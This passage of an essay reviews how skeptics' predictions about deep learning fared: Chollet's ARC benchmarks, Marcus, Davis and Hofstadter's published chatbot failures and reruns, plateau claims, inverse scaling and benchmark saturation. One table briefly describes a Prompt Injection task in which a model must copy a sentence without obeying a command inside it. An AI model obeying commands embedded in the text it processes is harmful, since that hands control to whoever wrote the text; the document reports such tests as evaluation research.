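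Much of the difficulty came from the setup. ARC Prize's standard software passes on only the notes a model chooses to keep, so the model loses the rest of its reasoning as it plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models scored 99 per cent on the public games without changes to their parameters.

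ARC Prize then began testing with both its standard software and an adapter that preserves a model's reasoning. The scores below come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard software | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

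The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter score better measures whether these models can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, though its best run cost about $19,000.

### What Chollet conceded and what he still maintains

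Chollet wrote ARC Prize's analysis on the day OpenAI announced o3. He called the model "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and wrote that it fixed the fundamental limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they knew when faced with something new. This was a large concession from someone who had spent five years saying that the field was on the wrong track.

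Chollet did not accept that scaling had produced o3's results. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. In his account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that fits the prompt, while o3 searches through many chains of reasoning, each of which amounts to a new program written in English. He admitted that this was speculation about how o3 worked.

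The account is rather convenient for Chollet, who had recommended program search in 2019. If any written reasoning counts as a program, then almost any success by a reasoning model confirms his advice. He did point out two differences: instructions in English can't be checked by running them, as Python can, and he thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written. The second point looks doubtful, since reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct answers. He also concluded that "architecture is everything", although OpenAI had not published o3's architecture and a change in training could explain the result just as well.

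Chollet still denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence, because it failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected its score to fall to perhaps under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of language models but said that general intelligence still needed new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025*, which Chollet co-wrote, maintained that reasoning models remain limited to areas that their knowledge covers. That claim has become harder to defend since GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games from scratch, though one could reply that the games use only basic concepts that any large model knows well.

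Chollet's standard is that machines will have general intelligence when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for machines. The ARC Prize Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. If ordinary people find those tasks hard too, machines will have come close to meeting Chollet's standard, even if the foundation doesn't announce it.

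### Why the scores rose

The case for Chollet is that scores barely moved while labs enlarged their models, then jumped once systems could adapt, search or reason at answer time. Greenblatt, for example, raised GPT-4o's score more than eightfold without altering the model. Results from tiny networks also support his case. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' examples in an hour and a half. It solved 44 per cent of the public set, far more than GPT-4o did by answering directly. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's network got 7 per cent, and another contestant's network, with 76 million parameters and also no pre-training, reached 35.69 per cent.

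However, the systems with the highest scores were mostly large pre-trained networks, and their extra methods would have been of little use without that training. GPT-4o could write thousands of plausible Python programs only because it had learned Python from a huge amount of text. Some of the systems' skill also came from training on many similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned. OpenAI trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and other researchers released 400,000 artificial ones, even though Chollet had tried to design puzzles that were hard to generate in bulk. The Decoder, in *The ARC benchmarks' fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, described this as the usual life cycle of a benchmark, in which labs optimise for a score until they reach it.

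*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet had acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. The complaint is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because it looks quite unlike the earlier versions and the generation of models that mastered it has also proved long-open theorems.

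Critics have also objected that ARC Prize replaces its test whenever machines pass it, which is only partly fair. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he would keep adding puzzles, and work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before any model came close to passing the first version. But each version has lasted less time than the one before. Machines took five years to pass 85 per cent on the first, at most 21 months on the second, and less than six months on the third.

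Chollet's narrow claim, that pre-training alone would not pass the test, was right about every model tested. Scores did rise somewhat, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 14 per cent in 2024 by answering directly, but even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they could not reason first. Chollet set no deadline, so the claim that no amount of pre-training would ever be enough is formally still open. Even so, it is one of the skeptics' best predictions, because he published the test in advance and researchers spent years trying to beat it.

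The broad claim that deep learning would need a different foundation was wrong about these tests. In 2019 Chollet thought it critical for people to write a special programming language with basic human concepts built in, and to search for solutions in it. Symbolic search is still useful. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13 per cent of public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the best neural entry of 2025, it solved 31.5 per cent of the contest's puzzles, still far below the scores of the 2026 winners. When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it invented a compact symbolic language to write down their rules, much like the one Chollet had wanted people to write.

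## Published examples of chatbot mistakes

Chollet's test used hidden puzzles and a fixed scoring rule. Much of the public criticism of language models relied on weaker evidence. Critics typed in some questions and published the model's absurd answers. Such an example proves that the model made the mistake at least once, but the critics usually wanted to show that learning from text was the wrong method.

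### The examples

In January 2020, Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, listing prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. For a prompt that added one trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the view, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can start out almost blank and learn nearly everything from experience. He called it "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

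Marcus and Davis tried GPT-3 that August. In their best-known prompt, a very thirsty person pours a glass of cranberry juice, adds a teaspoon of grape juice and can't smell the drink because of a bad cold. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another example, it got a wide table through a doorway by sawing the door in half. They argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had learned only how words go together, and that words like those in the juice story are often followed by a death. They concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

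They also wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". By Marcus's own figures, the text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes, while the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold. "Only a bit" also understated the improvement, since GPT-3 did much better on the Winograd schemas.

In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one of them because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". One was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" Smith concluded that such programs don't know what any of the words mean, so nobody should rely on them for predictions or advice.

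Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 questions that made no sense. GPT-3 answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in June 2022, Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and said there were no concepts behind them. He was milder about the method than the others were, and thought that networks which could also see, hear and act might eventually form real concepts and recognise an absurd question. He wrote that consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

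### The same prompts on a newer model

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on the version of GPT-3 available that June. He had just bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome similar failures. Davis and Marcus responded within days by rerunning their whole set of prompts in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| Prompts | Number | Right | Wrong | Doubtful | Tested by |
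|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of GPT-2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Alexander |
| Failures of the 2020 GPT-3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Alexander |
| Nearly all the 2020 prompts, including past successes | 80 | 40 | 32 | 8 | Davis and Marcus |

Alexander concluded that the failures Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two. He accepted that Marcus might still be right that these models lacked some quality of human intelligence, but thought none of the examples showed this.

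On the full set, the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Some answers had in fact got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but its answer in 2022 was five.

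The objection is stronger than they made it, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each prompt right. If you rerun only its failures, it will get about half of them right without having improved. If you rerun six failures, it will get at least four right about a third of the time.

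Something like this happened with two of the six published failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) records GPT-3's responses to most prompts at two settings, one that always picked the likeliest continuation and one that allowed some randomness. GPT-3's answer to the table prompt was to saw the door in half at one setting and to take the table apart at the other. At one setting it sensibly continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, but at the other it changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed only the failures, but it linked to the full list, which includes both sensible answers. Two of Alexander's four clear successes came from these prompts.

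The success rate also understates progress, because the grading was strict. One answer about soup without a spoon failed only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Davis and Marcus agreed that the 2022 version was much less likely to write something bizarre.

Alexander credited the improvement to size, but his test couldn't establish that because the newer GPT-3 had received further training on human feedback, and OpenAI had not announced any increase in its size. Better evidence for scaling came in 2020, when Branwen and others gave Marcus's GPT-2 prompts to the original GPT-3, which differed from GPT-2 mainly in being over a hundred times larger. GPT-3 got most of them right, though the wording sometimes helped. One tester presented the questions as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 still answered that three plates with one cookie each held eight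 cookies in total.

### How many prompts the critic tried

A model that gets 90 per cent of simple questions right will make about ten mistakes in a hundred tries, enough for an article. Readers who see only the mistakes can't tell it from a model that is nearly always wrong.

Marcus and Davis were unusually open about how they selected their examples. They first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that it continued reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped, and called their totals "essentially meaningless". They had little control over the sample size because OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague had to run the prompts for them. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, described his later results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers.

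People who admired language models also chose which outputs to show. *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The Gradient*, *The Economist* discarded four duller or less coherent answers for each one it printed.

### Whether a different wording would have worked

Branwen argued in 2020 that sampling a model's answers can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. "What is six plus eight?" has endless wrong answers, so a model that answers 14 three times in ten almost certainly has some grasp of addition. The seven failures may be due to bad luck or a confusing prompt. This reasoning doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

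Early models were particularly easy to confuse because they continued text instead of answering questions. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe and got a rambling dialogue between a man and a boy. *Imitating Imitation* points out that their prompt ended with a stray quotation mark, as if a character in a story had just spoken. GPT-2 also wrote dialogue when given the same text, but when the prompt had "Question" and "Answer" labels, it replied "One" and attributed this to the journalist H. L. Mencken.

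Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection. When they turned the story into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 correctly answered that the cranberry and grape mixture was safe. But they wrote that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Their reply supports the claim that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not their further claim that it had no idea how words relate to the world, because it answered correctly with one wording.

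### Hofstadter's questions and his change of mind

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, soon retried Hofstadter's questions with an instruction to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense, and GPT-3 often did. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. A reader of the post found some support for this. With the same instruction, GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to a sensible question about who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. Another reader got better results on such questions by having GPT-3 produce 20 answers and keep the most likely one.

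The instruction also made the task much easier, as one reply under the post explained. If one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense, then to be 80 per cent sure that a particular question is nonsense, you need evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsensical question as in a sensible one. If you have been warned to expect one in three to be nonsense, evidence eight times as likely is enough. You might get that from an odd combination of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", without understanding either.

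This makes the next result more impressive. In late 2022, according to another reader, the newly released ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions correctly without the instruction. (One of them even has an answer of sorts, since an asylum seeker once walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.)

By mid-2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and now thought they might overtake people in five years or perhaps twenty. He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. The change may have been less sudden than it looks, because according to the post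 with the transcript, he had voiced similar worries in private since at least 2014.

Hofstadter did not withdraw all of his criticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as saying it would be "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. His 2022 remark about consciousness is too vague to score because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

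### Whether someone had fixed the answers

When Smith repeated his question about the stairs on 18 March 2022, GPT-3 twice sensibly advised against it. The next day it gave better answers to several questions it had not answered directly the day before. OpenAI had mentioned a team of about 40 contractors, and Smith suspected that they were correcting embarrassing answers by hand.

OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit the model's answers. The contractors had written and ranked sample answers, which the company used to train GPT-3 further. The answers probably changed overnight because they came from different versions of the model. A reader found that Smith's answers from 18 March matched the older of the two versions OpenAI offered, and those from 19 March matched the newer. Smith accepted that he had been wrong about the editing, though the sudden improvement still puzzled him.

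A published mistake can also get into a later model's training text, along with the critic's explanation of the right answer. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus noted that nobody outside the companies could rule this out, because the companies kept their training data secret. The usual check is to ask the model a new question that requires the same reasoning. Alexander did this for each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

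### Old mistakes and new ones

People often keep citing a chatbot's mistakes after the model that made them is out of date. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), by Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher at New York University, argued that researchers trying to counter hype were understating what the best models could do, partly by citing older systems' failures as if they were current. One of his main examples was Jia and Liang's 2017 study of distracting sentences. Similarly, Bender and Koller's GPT-2 prompts came out after GPT-3. Bowman feared that false claims about limits would make researchers less credible when they warned of real harms, and leave people less prepared for more powerful systems.

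Marcus reused the cranberry example in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022) as evidence that GPT-3 could not reason about the most basic everyday events. Three months later, the newer version's response to Alexander's prompt was that the thirsty drinker should take a sip and see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. When Davis and Marcus reran the example themselves, its response was that the drink would probably be fine but wouldn't taste great, and they graded this as flawed.

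Marcus wrote that what mattered was whether the general type of failure could be reproduced, not whether the same words still caused it, which was a better argument than any single example. When the instruction "Let's think step by step" became popular as a way to improve GPT-3's reasoning, Davis got a wrong answer despite it on his first try. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 worked through the question and answered nine months. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, provided that it was basically the same design with more data.

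Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. GPT-4 did make such mistakes, so the prediction was right, but it was also very safe. If chatbots answer a billion questions a day and get one in 10,000 badly wrong, they make 100,000 bad mistakes a day. Critics could keep finding new examples almost indefinitely, even as the models became more reliable than most people.

A test of Marcus's argument would measure how often the mistakes occur. Someone would have to write large sets of new questions of one type without trying them on any model first, ask successive models and people each question several times, and publish every result. Marcus would be right that companies were only fixing examples if the latest model failed about as often on each new set as its predecessor had on the last one, and wrong if the failure rate on unseen questions kept falling towards the human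 rate. It would also help to record how complicated a question has to be before a model fails, since Marcus guessed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs instead of one.

MechReasoner comes fairly close to this for physical reasoning, and GPT-5.5 got far fewer of its questions wrong than o3, though still a good many. So new mistakes of the same type keep appearing, as Marcus said, but less often. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one. He was largely wrong about the simple prompts of 2020, although the improvement came partly from human feedback as well as size.

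Davis has kept testing new models, and his questions have become harder. The list in his *Reports on Informal Experiments* includes questions from 2020 about everyday situations, such as the frogs on a log. By July 2025 he was giving ChatGPT problems from high-school and introductory undergraduate mathematics.

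## Predictions that measured gains were flattening out

Skeptics used benchmark scores to judge whether progress was slowing, which lists of models' mistakes can't show. From 2017, several of them thought the gains were running out.

On 18 December 2017, Chollet wrote that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" on most of the problems where it had brought dramatically better results (vision and speech). Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his paper on ten limits of deep learning, and cited Chollet as one of the leading figures who had begun to imply that the field was approaching a wall.

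The table gives the best published error rates on three standard tests. For ImageNet, the network again gets five guesses per picture. The speech figures are roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

| Test | Before | 2016 and 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 6.7% (2014), 3.6% (2015) | 3.0%, then 2.3% | 1.2% (2021) |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 8.0% (2015) | 5.9%, then 5.1% | 4.3% (2021) |
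| LibriSpeech audiobooks, harder half | 13% (2015) | about 8.6% (2017) | 2.5% (2021) |

Chollet was right about the first two tests. The ImageNet error fell by 3 percentage points in the year to 2015 but by only about 1 point in the four years after 2017, while the computing required rose steeply. On the audiobook test, though, the error fell by about 70 per cent after he wrote, so the slowdown did not appear on every test. He was also describing diminishing returns, which a power law predicts, rather than a plateau. He left out language, where scaling was about to produce its largest gains.

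### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known plateau claim is the title of Marcus's Nautilus essay of 10 March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Marcus was more cautious in the text, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and perhaps nearing a point of diminishing returns.

Much of the essay is about when deep learning can be trusted. Marcus held that it suits jobs where a rough answer will do, like finding a rabbit in a photo collection, but not those where one error can kill. He warned that the self-driving car industry had largely bet on scale. The scaling laws didn't reassure him, because they measured how well a model predicts words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He also thought they might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks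 with symbolic programs. He argued that so much knowledge already exists in symbolic form that it would be foolish to make a network relearn it all, and that symbolic programs do arithmetic reliably and are easier to inspect.

Marcus's testable claim was that, for models larger than GPT-3, scaling had started "to falter on some measures, such as toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning, and common sense". His source was DeepMind's report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models*, by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021). He added that a Google paper had found larger models to be more fluent but no more trustworthy. That paper, *LaMDA*, by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), describes a family of models built for conversation.

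Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes the effect of size unusually easy to see. The largest, Gopher, beat the best smaller model on all but 16 of 152 tasks. These are some of the results for the three largest models:

| Measure | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 25 continuations of a toxic prompt include a toxic one | 91% | 87% | 89% |
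| TruthfulQA, no examples (guessing gives 22.6%) | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| TruthfulQA, ten examples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% |
| Temporal Sequences, a reasoning task | 21.9% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| High-school reading comprehension | 26.0% | 30.6% | 71.6% |

On toxicity, Marcus described the evidence correctly. Larger models matched the tone of a prompt more closely, so they continued a rude opening rudely. This is expected of models trained to predict text, some of which is abusive. Thoppilan and colleagues likewise found that size alone hardly improved LaMDA's safety. Further training on 8,000 conversations rated by people did improve it, and scaling then helped too. In March 2024, Marcus accepted in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that toxic language had become less common in ordinary use, though people could still easily provoke it. He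 was right that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem, but the remedy was further training of the same networks, without any symbolic parts.

He was wrong about what his own source found on truthfulness. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception or a lazy guess. For example, when reminded that the French speak French and the English speak English, Gopher answered that Austrians speak Austrian. GPT-2, GPT-3 and two other model families had done worse on the test as they grew, but the Gopher family did better with size in every version that Rae and colleagues tried. The share of LaMDA's factual claims that a reliable source could support also rose with size, so "no more trustworthy" is an overstatement.

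Marcus could have made a better case from a different result in the Gopher report. Beyond about a billion parameters, the models got no better at distinguishing false claims from claims they lacked the information to judge. OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4 also show uneven progress. GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before its training on human feedback, but much more accurate afterwards.

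The reasoning scores were poor, and Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematics and logic. But in January 2022 Google researchers had already described a way around the problem, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples show a model how to write out intermediate steps. It raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from about 18 to 57 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that the method helps most when the model is large, the problem takes several steps and the scaling curve is fairly flat. So a flat curve could mean that the model had to answer immediately when it needed to work through intermediate steps. Marcus was right about the effect of size alone on the models he cited, but his claim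 was wrong as a limit on deep learning, because reasoning models have gone on to prove long-open conjectures.

Common sense is the measure on which plain scaling did most to refute him. Gopher's family improved with size on all four common-sense tests, but GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored within 1.5 points of each other on two of them. Rae and colleagues suspected that still larger models might not do substantially better. One of the two tests was HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and on which all three models scored about 80 per cent. A year after the essay, GPT-4 scored 95.3. (It saw ten examples first, but examples had made almost no difference to GPT-3.)

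In autumn 2022 Marcus pointed to another flat curve, this time on a test of implied meaning. For example, if someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?", the reply "I wore gloves" means no. The best model scored 80.6 per cent, and most of the others improved little with size. Marcus wrote that levelling off at 80 per cent on even one task this important "might spell game over for scaling". In later results from the test's creators, people averaged about 86 per cent, and GPT-4 matched them when it reasoned in steps.

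### False statements in current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now measures separately how often a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics and allows a model to decline to answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, and its hallucination rate is 25 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right.

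When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard has risen from 57 per cent earlier in 2026 to 79 per cent now, from Claude Fable 5.2. The lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard is 4 per cent, from two versions of Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8 per cent. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it presumably declines most of the questions, which suggests that declining to answer instead of guessing depends much more on training than on size.

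Chatbots have done worse on false stories in the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. They repeated the claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later, according to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Claude repeated 10 per cent and Inflection's Pi 57 per cent (Euronews, 2025). The rate probably rose partly because chatbots had begun to search the web, where they found the false stories, and to answer questions they would once have declined. It was still more than 28 per cent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), though that audit used only ten false claims. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on Chinese,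 Iranian and Russian propaganda. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution.

The forecast about truthfulness was partly right. Models answer far more factual questions correctly than they did in 2022, but their answers still include falsehoods, and their scores have not risen steadily on every test.

### Larger models that did worse

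On some tasks, scores fell as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling*. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions, which the organisers tried on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants could not use. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers did not award the $100,000 grand prize because no entry demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

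One winner was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. On average he can expect

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

dollars, so he should refuse. He plays anyway and happens to win $5. The right answer is still that he made a bad decision. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples, and in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. Two rules fit those examples: work out the average, or just look at who won.

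The smallest models couldn't follow either rule, so they answered at random. At about 10²² training operations, models began to base their answers on the outcome, which made them wrong more often than chance. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

A curve that falls and then recovers is called U-shaped. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried all 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six of the tasks became U-shaped and one improved steadily with size. These four still got worse:

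| Task | What the model had to do | PaLM with one solved example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after being told that π is 462 | Flat | – |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End the sequence A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly | U-shaped | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help explain a decision, not one already given | U-shaped | Good |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it | U-shaped | – |

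Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that resembles it, which medium-sized models learn to do and larger ones learn to ignore. McKenzie and colleagues were less impressed by the recoveries. On three of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. One of the three was Memo Trap, which asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". GPT-4 was more likely than any GPT-3 model to choose "fonder" instead. McKenzie and colleagues also expected larger models to remain vulnerable to prompt injection, because training did not teach them to separate their instructions from the text they were working on.

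Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of that is probably chance, since a smaller model will do better on a few problems in any long list. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate when they reason for longer. These results are good evidence that larger models aren't better at everything, but weak evidence for a general plateau, because performance that fell as models grew so often improved again with still larger models.

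### BIG-bench

Three months after his essay, Marcus found support in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 442 authors had assembled to test the limits of language models. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he stressed the BIG-bench paper's conclusion that some progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". He described the tasks that weren't improving as the wall.

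The best models soon beat the average human rater on 65 per cent of the tasks in BIG-Bench, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). To isolate the hard tasks, researchers at Google then dropped every task on which a model had beaten the average rater, along with those that were too small, too complicated or awkward to score, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains. The remaining 23 became BIG-Bench Hard. In October 2022 the same researchers reported that code-davinci-002, which had mastered SCAN's longer commands, beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 when it wrote out its steps.

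By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90 per cent, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced every task with a harder one. On the new set, the best ordinary model scored 9.8 per cent and the best reasoning model 44.8, on an average that gives extra weight to a model's worst tasks. The scores were low partly because Kazemi and colleagues kept making each task harder until two chosen models both scored below 70 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of model is more informative, and it supports the sentence Marcus quoted. New approaches did matter, although the first of them was only a different way of writing the prompt.

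### Was GPT-4 near a ceiling?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly surpassed it for the rest of the year. The pause encouraged more claims of a plateau. In the best-known one, Bill Gates reportedly told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that October that the technology seemed to have reached a plateau and that GPT-5 might not be much better than GPT-4, though he allowed that he could be wrong. In his 2024 review of the essay, Marcus listed Gates, LeCun, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman as people who had recognised that a plateau might be coming. That prediction is too vague to score. Including Altman also seems to overstate his view, because the remark Marcus describes is that nobody would really know what GPT-5 could do until it existed.

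The forecast attributed to Gates is specific enough to test, and it was wrong about abilities. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1 in the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 was already an improvement on GPT-4. Gates would have had a better case if he had meant only pre-training. By OpenAI's measure, the loss fell only slightly between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the faster decline did not begin until 2026.

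### When a score misleads

Scores on a benchmark can flatten because models are already close to the maximum, which is why companies stopped including BIG-Bench Hard in their announcements. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three popular tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming from its overall index for the same reason.

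Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling further. Suppose 5 per cent of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that really gets 4 per cent of questions wrong will score about 91 per cent, and a successor that gets only 1 per cent wrong will score about 94. The real errors have fallen by three-quarters, but the measured errors have fallen by only a third. A 2021 study estimated that about 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set were wrong, so some of the slowdown that Chollet noticed may have come from the labels.

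A score can also rise without much gain in ability. If a fifth of the questions have leaked into the training text, and a model answers all of those correctly and half of the rest, it will score 60 per cent instead of 50. Rae and colleagues removed documents that closely resembled test questions from Gopher's training text, but warned that some might remain.

Training on one test's practice questions can have a larger effect. On the high-school reading test where Gopher scored 71.6 per cent, a system built from ALBERT models, with 223 million parameters each, scored 90.5 per cent after training on thousands of the test's own practice questions. Rae and colleagues could not tell whether the system read better or had learned regularities in how people write such questions. Kazemi and colleagues found a clear case of such a regularity in BIG-Bench Hard, in a task where the model must name a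 shape from its drawing commands. Whenever there are three commands to draw a line, the answer is "triangle", so a model can get those questions right by counting those commands.

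## Predictions that money, chips or text would run out

The cost of larger models could stop progress even if the scaling curves held. Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, predicted a limit on spending in an interview with *Wired* in early December 2019. He said that the leading experiments cost seven figures and that the cost was rising tenfold a year, but "it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures, it's not possible" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*). He also expected the field to hit a wall at some point, a remark that gave Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) its title.

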